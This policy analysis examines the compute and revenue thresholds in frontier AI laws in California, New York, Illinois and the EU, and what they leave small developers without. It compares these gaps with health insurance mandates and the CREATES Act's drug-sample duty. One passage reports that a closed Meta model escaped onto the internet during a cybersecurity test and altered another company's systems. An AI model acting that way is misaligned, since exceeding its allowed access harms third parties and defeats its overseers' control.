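New York made a similar change after its governor had signed the law. She approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026, which take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The first version (New York State Senate, *S. 6953-B*) counted a company as a large developer if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computation for such models. The amending bill (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) replaced this test with California's two tiers.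 A start-up that had spent $150 million on training a frontier model but earned $50 million a year would count as a large developer under the first version but not the second.

An earlier version of the act also covered some distilled models, which a developer trains on a larger model's output. The threshold was $5 million in computing costs, CSIS reports. Legislators also removed this provision, which was the part of the act most likely to reach a small team with a capable model.

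New York's amended act exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. A university laboratory that trained a model with 10^26 operations for such research would have no duties under the act, and no right to the tests a company would use on a model of that size. The act also requires large frontier developers, the companies with the most safety tooling, to pay a proportionate share of the cost of the office that enforces it. The money is for administering the act and does not pay for safety tools for anyone else.

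Illinois adopted the same tiers on 6 July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* calls it the first state to require yearly independent audits, which start in 2028 for large frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. An auditor could see a test that a small developer needs, but the audited company may forbid copying and note-taking, require the auditor to work on its premises and impose confidentiality. The public gets a summary of the findings and a redacted report. The act's provisions on frameworks, audits and incident reports do not entitle other developers to anything more.

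### Federal proposals and voluntary reviews

In September 2026, the United States still had no mandatory federal safety rules for frontier models. Members of both parties had put forward proposals, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who were working together in the House, and John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar in the Senate. Lehane wrote that month that several serious proposals were "taking shape" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

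A federal statute could replace the state laws. The White House asked for this in its March 2026 legislative recommendations, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress copied the states' approach, little would change for small developers, because they would still be exempt.

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies let the government examine models before release. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The order sets no computation threshold. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, it lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as frontier models.

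As of August 2026, the US review programme apparently excluded open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, who feared restrictions on Chinese open models. He cites Meta's Muse Spark, whose closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would have needed no review under the exclusion.

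Opponents of including open models reply that reviewing their safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by retraining. That comparison is weak because a company that offers retraining on its own servers can watch what customers do and cut them off, which is impossible once the weights are public. A better answer is that a review can also test how the model behaves without its safeguards.

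The exclusion frees open-weight developers from the programme's burden but also deprives them of its help. Government specialists examine a participating company's model before release, including for national security risks that few private testers can assess. A start-up that publishes weights would have to find and pay for comparable expertise.

### The scope that Anthropic and OpenAI want

Anthropic asked Congress in June 2026 for mandatory testing, review of the results by at least one independent evaluator, and government power to block dangerous releases. Quartz reports that the proposed rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

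The spending test closes a gap in the state laws, which measure a company's resources by its revenue. Few people would call a laboratory a small developer if it earned $100 million a year and spent $1.5 billion on research. If that laboratory had trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Anthropic's proposal would cover it, but SB 53 would not, because the model used too little compute. Even if it trained a model with four times as much compute, its revenue would place it in SB 53's lower tier, where it would not have to publish a framework.

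OpenAI's position in September was less exact. Lehane asked for rules based on capability but gave no figures. He also wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", arguing that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. OpenAI publishes open-weight models itself, so it has a commercial interest in this position.

Both companies would exempt small developers, and the requirements that Quartz and Lehane describe all concern a developer's own models. Lehane does want to write industry standards with other frontier laboratories, which might lead them to share methods with each other. He also endorsed SB 813, a Californian bill that would set up a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks. A larger number of qualified assessors could eventually make testing cheaper for everyone, but a small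 developer would still have to pay them.

### One company below every threshold

Take an invented company in Lyon with twelve employees and $2 million in annual revenue. It trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and publishes the weights under an open-source licence. People in California, New York and Illinois download it. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

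6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is about a third of the level at which the AI Act's basic duties start, and less than 1/2,000 of the threshold in the state laws.

The laws require very little of the company. SB 53 encourages developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. A separate California law, which has no computation threshold, requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation on their training data. If the company turned its model into a high-risk product, the AI Act's rules for such products would apply. Ordinary negligence and consumer protection laws apply in any case.

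The developer is also entitled to little. The French authorities must offer it training, advice and priority for a sandbox place if it meets the sandbox's conditions. The AI Office must provide it with templates. It can read what frontier developers publish, with any redactions. If it abandoned its own model and built a product on someone else's closed model, it could demand documentation. But if its engineers worry that their own model might help someone make a pathogen, none of the provisions described above entitles them to another developer's biological tests, classifiers or staff time.

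As the company grows, the first list changes much more than the second. The table tracks the company as it trains larger models and continues to publish them, assuming that the New York and Illinois laws have fully taken effect.

| Training computation | Annual revenue | Duties added at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP | $2 million | Documentation on training data (California) |
| 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP | $10 million | Copyright policy and training-data summary (EU) |
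| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $50 million | Documentation for regulators and downstream providers, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity (EU) |
| 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | $400 million | Short public reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection (California, with similar reporting in New York and Illinois) |
| 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | $600 million | Published safety framework, risk summaries (all three states), yearly audit (Illinois) |

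The third stage is the hardest because the company loses the open-source exemption and must evaluate its model for systemic risks, with a tenth of the revenue that would make it a large developer under California law. It could ask the AI Office for support if it had signed the code, but it would have no stronger claim to other developers' tools than when it had twelve employees.

In the formula for reach, the share of eligible developers, e, is zero for developers that train their own models, because no law has created anything for them to be eligible for. Changing the thresholds would move companies between rows of the table but would not change e.

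### The case for thresholds, and the case against

Compliance has fixed costs. If writing a framework, reporting on it and hiring an auditor cost $1 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and half the revenue of the company in Lyon. Large companies could absorb such costs and might even welcome them if they drove out competitors. The California Legislature found that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and gave this as a reason for its approach.

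Thresholds also let regulators focus their work, since officials can examine 18 models closely but not the nearly two million on Hugging Face. Computation is more practical to use than more direct measures of danger because a developer can calculate it before training begins. SB 53 directs the state's technology department to give weight to this early certainty when it reviews the definitions, along with simplicity and figures that outsiders can check. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would track risk better, but a company would have to run expensive tests to learn whether the law's testing requirements applied to it.

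The main objection is that computation doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a model is. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, he warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

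Better training methods make this more likely. If they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of six each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 after about 15 months and 10^24 after about two and a half years. A much smaller company could then reach that capability and have no duties under the state laws. It would also have no safety duties under the AI Act unless the AI Office designated its model.

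It is unclear whether the 10^26 line covers even today's leading developers. The three models that Epoch AI placed above it in May 2026 came from xAI and OpenAI. Other companies may have crossed it without saying so, but outsiders can't easily verify this when the figures are unpublished. Anthropic chose 10^25 for its own proposal, which suggests that it also considers the states' line too high.

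Fixed thresholds can also cover too many developers. Mondaq cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is right, the threshold will begin to cover companies well behind the frontier, as Ball expects. In the states, the revenue test would exempt most of them from the heavier duties, but the AI Act has no such test.

The usual remedy is to let a regulator designate individual models, as the AI Office can. Legislators dropped a much weaker version from a draft of SB 53. It would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but covering those developers would still have required new legislation. Designation works reasonably well for a closed model, whose developer can add safeguards after the decision, but it may well come too late for an open-weight model, because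 evidence of danger tends to appear after people have downloaded the weights.

The objections show that exempt models will sometimes be dangerous, but they don't justify requiring a twelve-person company to undergo an annual audit. They are a better argument for helping exempt developers test their models. So far legislators have used thresholds only to decide who has duties under the law. A legislature could keep a high threshold for the companies that must supply tools and set no minimum size for those that receive them.

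California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider input from academics and the open-source community. But under the statute, the review must aim to keep the definitions focused on the frontier and on well-resourced developers. The department could recommend a different threshold, but it has no mandate to recommend help for developers below it.

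## Whom health insurance mandates miss, and what repaired the gaps

For decades, American health insurance law has required some parties to provide coverage to others, often with exemptions for small firms. Researchers have measured who is left out, and legislators have tried several ways to close the gaps. AI law has no comparable record yet.

Most Americans under 65 have health insurance through their own job or a relative's. This insurance covers almost 157 million people, according to the *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), for which the health policy organisation KFF interviewed 1,937 employers with ten or more workers. The employer chooses the plan and pays most of the premium. Covering a single worker costs $9,804 a year on average, of which the worker pays $1,672.

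Americans use the word "mandate" for several kinds of health insurance law. An individual mandate requires people to have insurance, and an employer mandate requires employers to buy it for their staff. A benefit mandate requires insurers' plans to cover a particular condition or treatment (Webber and Bailey, *The Political Roots of Health Insurance Benefit Mandates*). A state might use one to make insurers pay for fertility treatment or therapy.

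### Plans that state law cannot reach

A state benefit mandate binds insurers, so it helps only people whose employer buys insurance. Many large employers self-insure, meaning they pay their employees' medical bills themselves and hire an insurance company only to process the claims. The company named on an employee's insurance card may therefore bear none of the risk.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, stops states from requiring self-insured employer plans to add benefits. This federal law overrides most state laws that relate to private employers' benefit plans. States can still regulate insurance, but they may not treat a self-insured plan as an insurer. Two neighbours with cards from the same insurance company can therefore have different rights. If their state requires insurers to cover fertility treatment, the one whose employer bought insurance is entitled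 to that coverage, while the one with a self-insured plan has it only if her employer chose to include it.

KFF found that 71% of covered workers were in self-insured plans in 2026, up from 63% ten years earlier. The share was 25% at firms with 10 to 199 workers and 85% at larger ones. These figures imply that small firms employ about 23% of covered workers, since (0.23 × 25%) + (0.77 × 85%) is about 71%. Of every 100 covered workers, about 65 are in self-insured plans at large firms and 6 at small ones, so large employers account for roughly nine-tenths of the gap. The 71% slightly overstates how many workers state mandates miss, because the survey includes public employers, whose plans ERISA does not exempt from state law.

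A gap of this kind does less harm than its size suggests, because large employers tend to offer good benefits anyway. Several states require insurers to cover in vitro fertilisation, for example, and KFF found that 47% of firms with 5,000 or more workers covered it in their largest plan, compared with 24% of firms with 200 to 999 workers. State mandates thus miss many of the employers most likely to cover it without being required to. But at least some of the largest firms do not cover it, and a state cannot require them to if they self-insure.

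Employers do not seem to have created the gap by self-insuring to avoid state mandates. *Impact of State Health Insurance Mandates on Self Insurance* (Simon 2014) compared employers' choices with the mandates in their states and found no discernible effect on larger employers, though the results were preliminary and the data ended in 2005. A simpler explanation is that a company with 10,000 workers can predict its yearly medical costs fairly well and has little need to pay an insurer to bear the risk, while one case of cancer could ruin the budget of a company with 20 workers.

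Congress can bind self-insured plans directly, and sometimes does.

### Mental health parity and the small-employer exemption

Many plans used to cover mental illness less generously than physical illness. A plan might pay for 20 visits a year to a therapist but set no limit on visits to a heart specialist. In 1996 Congress barred lower dollar limits for mental health care. The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008 also barred stricter visit limits, higher copayments and other unequal restrictions. The act applies to self-insured plans, so it covered millions of workers whom state parity laws could not reach.

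But Congress exempted employers with 50 or fewer workers. An employee of a 40-person firm could have a plan that covered only 20 therapy visits a year unless state law required more, which it could not do if the plan was self-insured. Exempting the employer removed the employee's right to equal coverage, because no other party had a duty to provide it.

The usual argument for the exemption is that small firms need not offer insurance at all, so an expensive requirement might lead them to drop it. But the Congressional Budget Office expected parity to raise premiums by only about 0.4%. At 2026 prices that is about $39 a year for a single worker, or less than $1,600 for a firm with 40 of them. A small firm might face a larger increase than the average, but the act also lets a plan of any size claim a temporary exemption if compliance raises its total costs by at least 2% in the first year.

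The parity act also left a gap for workers at firms of every size, because it does not require plans to cover mental illness. It requires equal treatment only if a plan covers both medical and mental health care, so an employer could comply by dropping mental health benefits.

### The cost of a fiftieth employee

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, or ACA, requires larger employers to offer insurance or risk a penalty. An employer is large if it had at least 50 full-time-equivalent employees in the previous year. Anyone who works 30 or more hours a week counts as one, and part-time workers count as fractions, so two people on 15 hours a week add up to roughly one. The penalty applies if the employer does not offer coverage to at least 95% of its full-time staff and at least one of them gets federally subsidised insurance on an exchange, a public marketplace for health plans. The formula is

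annual penalty = t × (F − 30),

where F is the number of full-time employees and t is an amount that rises each year. The statute started t at $2,000. It was $2,265 in 2017, according to Mulligan (2020), in *The Employer Penalty, Voluntary Compliance, and the Size Distribution of Firms*.

A firm with 49 full-time employees, no part-timers and no health plan owes no penalty. If it hired a 50th full-time employee, it would owe 20 × $2,265 = $45,300 a year at the 2017 rate, because the formula exempts only the first 30 employees. Taylor Benefits Insurance's *Large Group Health Insurance Statistics 2025–2026 (Costs, Participation & Compliance)* gives the 2026 rate as $3,340, which would raise the penalty to $66,800. Firms can deduct wages from taxable income but not the penalty, so Mulligan calculates that for a business taxed at 39%, the 2017 penalty was equivalent to about $69,000 in extra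 salary.

Such a firm may do better by staying small than by growing a little. Suppose each extra worker adds $8,000 a year to profit before any penalty. At the 2017 rate, a firm that grew from 49 workers to 56 would gain 7 × $8,000 = $56,000 and owe 26 × $2,265 = $58,890 in penalties. It would have to reach 57 workers before growth paid off. The firm could avoid the penalty by offering insurance, but if that costs more than the penalty, stopping at 49 is the cheapest choice.

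An employer could also cut hours. One with 40 full-time workers and 20 half-time ones has 50 full-time equivalents, but its penalty is only 10 × $2,265 = $22,650, because part-timers count towards the threshold but not the penalty. Cutting a full-time worker's week from 30 hours to 29 reduces the penalty by another $2,265 and removes any right the worker had to an offer of coverage.

### Did firms stay below the line?

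The most direct evidence comes from Mulligan's March 2017 survey of 745 managers and owners of businesses with 2 to 199 full-time employees. If the rule had kept firms small, unusually many businesses should have been just below the threshold, and unusually few of those should have offered insurance, since a firm with a health plan had no penalty to avoid.

Mulligan found that among businesses with 40 to 74 employees, those with fewer than 50 accounted for 45% of employment, up from 37% in a 2012 government survey. Businesses with 30 to 49 full-time equivalents were also 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer insurance than other businesses with similar pay, fringe benefits and industry. He attributes this shortfall to firms that had stayed small to avoid the penalty. Businesses of that size employed about 6.2 million people, and 26.7% of that is about 1.7 million. At an average of 43.4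 workers each, about 38,000 businesses had stayed small for this reason. A rougher method, comparing employment before and after the rule took effect, gave a range of 28,000 to 50,000. If each firm went without six or seven positions, the total would be around 250,000 positions.

The number of positions is much less certain than the pattern, because the survey did not measure how many each firm had given up. The 26.7-point estimate is also fragile. It fell by about two-thirds and lost statistical significance when Mulligan predicted firms' size only from what they reported for 2016. He acknowledges that some firms below the line may have dropped insurance without changing their size, although this would not explain why employment shifted towards firms with fewer than 50 workers. Another government survey showed that shift from 2015 to 2017, but by 2018 those firms' share of employment was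 back within its earlier range. Perhaps employers had come to expect weak enforcement, since the tax authority did not send its first penalty letters for 2016 until late 2018.

Studies of working hours disagree less than they first appear to. Dillender, Heinrich and Houseman (2016), in *Effects of the Affordable Care Act on Part-Time Employment*, estimated that the act increased involuntary part-time employment in retail, accommodation and food services by 500,000 to 700,000 people. They found no effect in most industries, according to *Evidence shows that the ACA is pushing a subset of U.S. workers*, a summary from their publisher, the Upjohn Institute. Even and Macpherson (2019), in *The Affordable Care Act and the Growth of Involuntary Part-Time Employment*, compared occupations with many affected workers to those with few, and attributed about 700,000 additional involuntary part-time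 workers without college degrees to the employer mandate.

Moriya, Selden and Simon (2016), however, found little change in part-time work in national data for 2005 to 2015. In an interview about the study, *Little Shift To Part Time Work As A Result of ACA*, Moriya recommended looking at later years, when the mandate had taken fuller effect. The government had waived all penalties for 2014 and applied a threshold of 100 employees for 2015, so the study could capture little of the response to the 50-employee rule unless firms had acted early. A large effect in restaurants and shops can also disappear in an average over the whole economy.

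Massachusetts had a much lower threshold of 11 employees from 2007 to 2013, but also a much smaller penalty. An employer that hired its eleventh worker without contributing adequately to insurance owed 11 × $295 = $3,245 a year. *The Employment Impact of Employer Insurance Mandate* (Lee, 2015) still found that employment at workplaces with roughly 11 to 50 workers fell by about 2% compared with smaller workplaces and other states. That is a surprisingly large drop for a charge per worker of about 1% of a $30,000 salary. The results were preliminary and covered the recession that began soon after the rule took effect, and earlier studies that Lee cites found no job losses.

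### Why many mandates changed little

The Congressional Research Service's *The Affordable Care Act and Small Business* estimated that 96.2% of employer firms were too small to owe the ACA's employer penalty. Those firms employed 27.6% of workers. Nearly all the larger firms already offered insurance, so the penalty could apply to less than 1% of firms. About 2.4% of employees worked for firms that were large enough to owe the penalty and offered no insurance.

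Jonathan Gruber, an economist at MIT, had found something similar for benefit mandates. In *State-Mandated Benefits and Employer-Provided Health Insurance* (1994), he tested the common complaint that state mandates made insurance too expensive for small firms. He compared small firms' coverage across states and over time as states adopted mandates, and found little effect, probably because most plans already included the benefits, even in states that did not require them. Such a mandate does little damage because it changes few plans, though it helps the minority whose employers had left the benefit out.

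Evidence from Massachusetts after it withdrew its mandate also suggests that most small firms did not need one. The state ended its rule for firms with 11 or more employees at the end of 2013, expecting the federal one to replace it, but the federal rule was late and exempted firms with fewer than 50 workers. Sommers, Shepard and Hempstead (2018) found in *Why Did Employer Coverage Fall In Massachusetts After The ACA?* that before the change, 72.2% of workers at firms with fewer than 50 employees had an employer that offered insurance. That share then fell by 1.8 percentage points relative to other states, while the share at larger firms did not change. If the mandate's end caused the whole drop, it affected only one in forty of the small-firm workers whose employers had offered insurance.

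The effect on firms with 11 to 49 workers was probably bigger than the data show, because the data combine them with smaller firms that were never subject to the state mandate. New federal subsidies also began in 2014 and gave employers another reason to drop coverage, so the paper treats its evidence on the mandate as suggestive.

### Who bears the cost

Lawrence Summers explained in *Some Simple Economics of Mandated Benefits* (1989) why even an expensive mandate need not destroy jobs. Suppose that a benefit costs the employer c per worker and that workers value it at αc, where α is usually between 0 and 1. The employer can now afford to pay c less in wages. Workers will accept αc less, because they are getting something they want. If α is 1, wages fall by the full cost and employment does not change. If α is 0, the mandate works like a tax on hiring. In a simple model with straight supply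 and demand curves, the fall in employment is proportional to

(1 − α) × c.

If a mandated benefit costs $5,000 per worker and workers value it at $4,000, α is 0.8. Wages then fall by $4,500, assuming employers and workers respond equally strongly to changes in pay. The employer's cost per worker rises by $500, and each worker gives up $4,500 in pay for a benefit they value at $4,000. The people the mandate is supposed to help therefore bear most of its cost, though they also get most of its value.

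Gruber tested this in a second 1994 study, *The Incidence of Mandated Maternity Benefits*. State and federal laws had required health plans to cover childbirth as fully as other care, which raised the cost of insuring women of childbearing age. He found that much of this cost came out of the wages of the groups the laws were meant to benefit, and those groups worked about as much as before.

The result holds only if wages can fall, which they can't for someone on the minimum wage, and if workers receive the benefit. Lee points out that when an employer pays a penalty instead of providing insurance, its labour costs rise but its workers get nothing. In Summers's terms, α is then 0. This may help explain why studies found the ACA's clearest effects in low-wage industries, where many employers had not offered insurance and wages had little room to fall.

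### Writing the missing benefits into small firms' plans

The ACA repaired much of the parity gap by changing what insurers could sell. Since 2014, most new plans for small employers have had to cover ten categories of "essential health benefits", including hospital care, maternity care, prescription drugs and mental health treatment. Federal rules also require insurers to cover mental health treatment at parity. A 40-person firm still has no duty to offer insurance, but if it buys an ordinary small-group plan, its employees get equal coverage even if the firm doesn't negotiate for it or understand the law.

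In 2013 the US health department estimated that 1.2 million people in small-group plans would gain mental health benefits they had lacked. Another 23.3 million already had some and would gain federal parity protection. Gruber's finding thus held for whether plans included the benefit, since most already did, but not for the benefit's quality. Counting only the plans that covered mental illness would have missed most of the problem.

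The repair works only for employers that buy insurance, and fewer small employers now buy conventional coverage. Insurers have begun selling them "level-funded" plans, which are legally self-insured. The employer pays a fixed monthly amount, as it would for insurance, and the money goes toward a claims fund and stop-loss insurance that covers most of the risk. KFF reports that these plans need not include all the essential health benefits, and that insurers may base the price on employees' health. The parity act also does not apply if the employer has 50 or fewer workers.

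In 2026, 38% of covered workers at firms with 10 to 199 workers were in level-funded plans, and half were in either a level-funded or another self-insured plan. These figures don't measure how many workers lack parity, since many of the firms have more than 50 employees and many of the plans probably include equal benefits. But the shift to these plans could weaken the repair for everyone else. If firms with young, healthy staff leave the regulated market for lower prices, average costs rise for the firms that stay. Premiums then rise, which gives the next-healthiest firms a reason to leave.

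### A tax credit that few employers claimed

Congress also tried to make insurance cheaper for small employers. Under the ACA, employers with fewer than 25 full-time-equivalent employees could claim a tax credit for part of the premiums they paid for their staff, according to a House Small Business Committee hearing memo (2016). The credit initially covered up to 35% of those premiums. It was smaller for firms with more than 10 full-time-equivalent employees or higher average wages.

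The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported in 2012 that about 170,300 employers had claimed the small-employer health tax credit for 2010, out of an estimated 1.4 million to 4 million that were eligible. Take-up was therefore between 4% and 12%. In 2014, about 181,000 employers claimed the credit, according to GAO's *Small Employer Health Tax Credit* (2016). Claims for 2010 came to $468 million, against an early forecast of $2 billion, and had grown only to $541 million by 2014, according to Accounting Today's *Few Small Businesses Claiming Obamacare Tax Credit*.

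Take-up was low partly because only employers that bought insurance could claim the credit, and 83% of very small employers offered none, according to one estimate that GAO cites. The credit was too small to persuade them to start. An employer that started paying $50,000 a year in premiums and received the full 35% would still be $32,500 worse off. Only 28,100 of the claimants in 2010 qualified for the full percentage. The average claim was about $2,750 per firm.

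The credit was also hard to calculate. An employer had to work out its number of full-time-equivalent employees and their average wage, then compare its premiums with the state average. A firm with ten employees might spend a good part of the credit on an accountant to do this. From 2014 Congress raised the maximum to 50%, but employers could claim it for only two consecutive years and generally had to buy their plan through a new exchange.

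### Exchanges for small businesses

The ACA set up these exchanges, known as SHOP, to give small employers some of the advantages of large ones. An employer could compare approved plans in one place and, in many states, let each worker choose among several. Most states limited the exchanges to firms with up to 50 workers, while four admitted firms with up to 100, according to a Trump White House critique of the employer mandate.

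The Congressional Budget Office had expected the exchanges to enrol millions of people, but in January 2017 the federal agency responsible for them counted about 27,000 employers and 233,000 people enrolled. For plans starting in 2018, the government stopped enrolling employers through its own website and sent them to insurers and brokers instead.

The SHOP exchanges had early technical problems, and the federal site opened for online enrolment a year late. But a working website might not have helped much, because small employers could already buy similar plans through brokers, who also explained the options and handled the paperwork. Apart from access to the tax credit, SHOP offered most of them little new. It also didn't lower premiums, the main reason many employers offered no plan.

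### Supplying what an exempt employer does not

The repair that most resembles a duty to supply another company's recipients came from religious objections to covering contraception. The ACA requires most health plans to cover it at no charge to the patient. Churches were exempt, but other religious employers, such as Catholic hospitals and universities, also objected. If the government had exempted them too, their employees would have lost a benefit that other workers had, so in 2013 it created an arrangement known as the accommodation.

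Once the objecting employer gave its insurer a notice, the insurer had to leave contraception out of the employer's plan and pay for it separately, at no cost to the employer or the employee. The employee could use the same pharmacy and insurer without applying for anything. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled for Hobby Lobby, a family-owned craft store chain that objected to some contraceptives, and the government later extended this accommodation to similar companies.

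The arrangement depended on someone being willing to pay. The government reasoned that insurers would not lose money, because contraception costs less than the pregnancies it prevents. A self-insured employer had no insurer that could save money this way, so the duty passed to the company that processed its claims. That company could recover its costs through an insurer on the federal exchange, and the insurer received a discount on its exchange fees. Even this did not reach everyone, because ERISA does not normally cover church-run plans, and without it the government had no power to make their claims processors pay.

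Some employers objected to the notice, arguing that signing it made them part of the process. In 2018 the Trump administration widened the exemption and made the accommodation optional. Employees of organisations that chose the full exemption then lost the separate payments. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the administration had the authority to do this, though litigation over the rules continued. The accommodation had protected employees well as long as their employers could not refuse it.

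### What carries over to AI tooling

ERISA's gap has a close counterpart in AI law. State benefit mandates miss employers that pay for care themselves, and the AI Act's duties to inform downstream providers miss developers that train their own models, because both sets of rules bind sellers and these employers and developers don't buy from one. The gap in AI law is likely to do more harm relative to its size, since the employers outside state mandates are mostly large and often offer generous benefits, while some developers that train their own models have only twelve employees.

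The accommodation shows that a legislature can excuse a small or unwilling party without leaving the people who depend on it unprotected, as long as someone else has a duty to supply them. It worked through insurers that already had the employees' details, a payment system and, at least in theory, a financial reason to cooperate. A frontier developer has none of these when dealing with an unrelated start-up. It may not know that the start-up exists, would have to adapt its tools to an unfamiliar model, and might be helping a competitor.

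A duty to share AI safety tools is less likely than the 50-employee rule to discourage companies from growing. Under that rule, one extra worker could cost a firm $45,300 a year, which was a lot for a business of that size. Sharing a few tools would take little of a frontier developer's staff time, so a company approaching $500 million in revenue would hardly stop growing to avoid it. If the same threshold also triggered audits, a duty to publish frameworks and large fines, companies might have more reason to stay below it.

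Insurance is a poor guide to whether small developers would use the tools they received. KFF found that 92% of workers had an employer that offered insurance to at least some staff, that 80% of workers at such firms were eligible, and that 74% of those eligible accepted. Together, these shares imply that about 54% of workers were covered by their own employer's plan, close to the 55% that KFF reports. Some of the rest had insurance through a spouse. Still, about a quarter of eligible workers declined coverage that was mainly for their own benefit, and a developer has even less reason to accept tools that mainly protect strangers.

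Suppose that a free safety classifier would cost a small developer $40,000 a year in computing and staff time to run, prevent $400,000 of expected harm to the public, and save the developer $10,000 in lost customers and legal trouble. The classifier would be worth a quarter of its running cost to the developer, so Summers's α would be 0.25. The developer would sensibly choose not to install it, although installing it would make the world $370,000 better off.

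α will be higher for some developers and some tools. A start-up that sells a chatbot to banks has paying customers who will leave if it misbehaves, so it may well want tests and filters. An open-weight developer gets little of the benefit from a test for biological misuse and may also have to delay its release if the model fails. The employees whom health insurance mandates missed mostly needed someone to offer them coverage. Some of the developers that a sharing duty would newly reach would also need a reason to accept the tools.

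## Duties to share in medicines, software security and online platforms

A generic is a copy of a brand-name drug, and its maker usually cannot win approval without samples of the original to test against. Generic makers readily accept the samples the law entitles them to, but the brand company can earn more by withholding them. American law therefore had to make a supplier help its own competitor, as a duty to share AI safety tools sometimes would.

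### Samples for a competitor's drug

A generic company does not have to repeat the brand company's clinical trials. It must show that its product is bioequivalent, meaning it matches the original in all relevant respects. It can usually buy samples of the brand drug through a wholesaler. Coleman's *Overview*, a presentation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how some brand companies reportedly set conditions that generic companies called impossible, barred wholesalers from selling to competitors, or argued that the drug's safety programme prohibited the sale when a drug's distribution was restricted. By December 2019, when Congress acted, companies could not get samples for 55 generic products, according to an FDA count in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The CREATES Act shows legislation can stop anticompetitive pharmaceutical industry practices*.

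The CREATES Act gives developers of generics and similar products a right to buy samples. The statute, which PolicyRisk's *§355–2 Actions for delays of generic drugs and biosimilar biological products* reproduces, sets out a short procedure:

1. The developer sends a request by certified or registered mail to a named officer of the brand company. It decides for itself how much of the drug its tests require.
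2. The brand company can protect itself by making a suitable offer within 14 days. The developer then has 7 days to accept.
3. The brand company must deliver within 31 days of receiving the request, at no more than the latest wholesale price and without extra conditions.
4. If it does not, the developer can sue in federal court.

Some drugs are dangerous enough that the FDA restricts who may handle them. To get samples of such a drug under the act, a developer must first apply for authorisation from the FDA, which has 120 days to respond. If the developer plans trials on people, it must show that its protections are comparable to those in the brand's safety programme. In the authorisation, the FDA states that selling the samples will not violate that programme, and the act protects the brand company from liability if the developer then handles the drug carelessly. These provisions remove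 two legitimate reasons the brand company might have for refusing to sell.

A brand company can also defend itself by proving that it had no stock, or that its wholesalers were free to sell the developer enough of the drug. Drugs are generally exempt for their first six months on the official shortage list.

If the developer wins, the court orders the sale and makes the brand company pay the developer's legal costs. It can order the sale before it settles any question about money. It must also award the developer a sum large enough to deter refusals if the brand company had no legitimate business justification for the delay or disobeyed the order. The upper limit depends on how much the drug earned while the developer waited:

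maximum award = R × (d − 31) / 365,

where R is the drug's yearly revenue, assuming steady sales, and d is the number of days between the request and delivery. For an invented drug that earns $300 million a year, a delivery after 200 days could cost the brand company up to $300 million × 169/365, or about $139 million. A fixed fine of $1 million would hardly matter to such a company, because the drug earns that much in about 29 hours.

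### A remedy that companies rarely use

By December 2024, only two lawsuits had cited the CREATES Act, and neither got past its opening stage, according to *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics* (Cox, 2024). Eisai, a brand company, filed one of them to have a court declare that it owed the other company nothing, then withdrew the case after the two sides talked.

The other case shows how the remedy works. In August 2020 the generic company Teva asked Amicus Therapeutics for two packs of Galafold, a treatment for Fabry disease. Amicus supplied them 265 days later, according to DLA Piper's *The Pharmaceutical Corner* (2021). Meanwhile Teva had requested 25 more packs, and Amicus offered two. Teva sued in July 2021 and dropped the case once Amicus agreed to supply the quantity Teva wanted, according to Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva Reflects Power Of CREATES Act*, so the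 court never decided whether a developer may choose any quantity.

Lawsuits are probably rare because the act worked, not because developers gave up on it, since people on opposing sides agree that it has reduced bad conduct. Representatives of the generic industry told the Washington Center for Equitable Growth that refusals to supply samples had entirely or almost entirely disappeared. The Center had campaigned for policies in the act, and it found no detailed studies to support this. But Cox, a lawyer who argues the brand companies' side, also accepts that the act has succeeded in its main aim of preventing bad conduct.

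Cox thinks the threat of a lawsuit may lead brand companies to supply developers who do not qualify, because a company can declare itself eligible and the brand company has no formal way to check. He also objects that the developer chooses the quantity. He is right that this weakens the defence based on a prompt offer, since an offer of two packs may not count if the developer says it needs 25. But he overstates the danger that an honest company will forfeit its revenue, because the court must first find that the company delayed without justification or disobeyed an order. An honest company is more likely to have to pay the other side's legal costs, since the statute does not excuse a losing brand company that acted in good faith.

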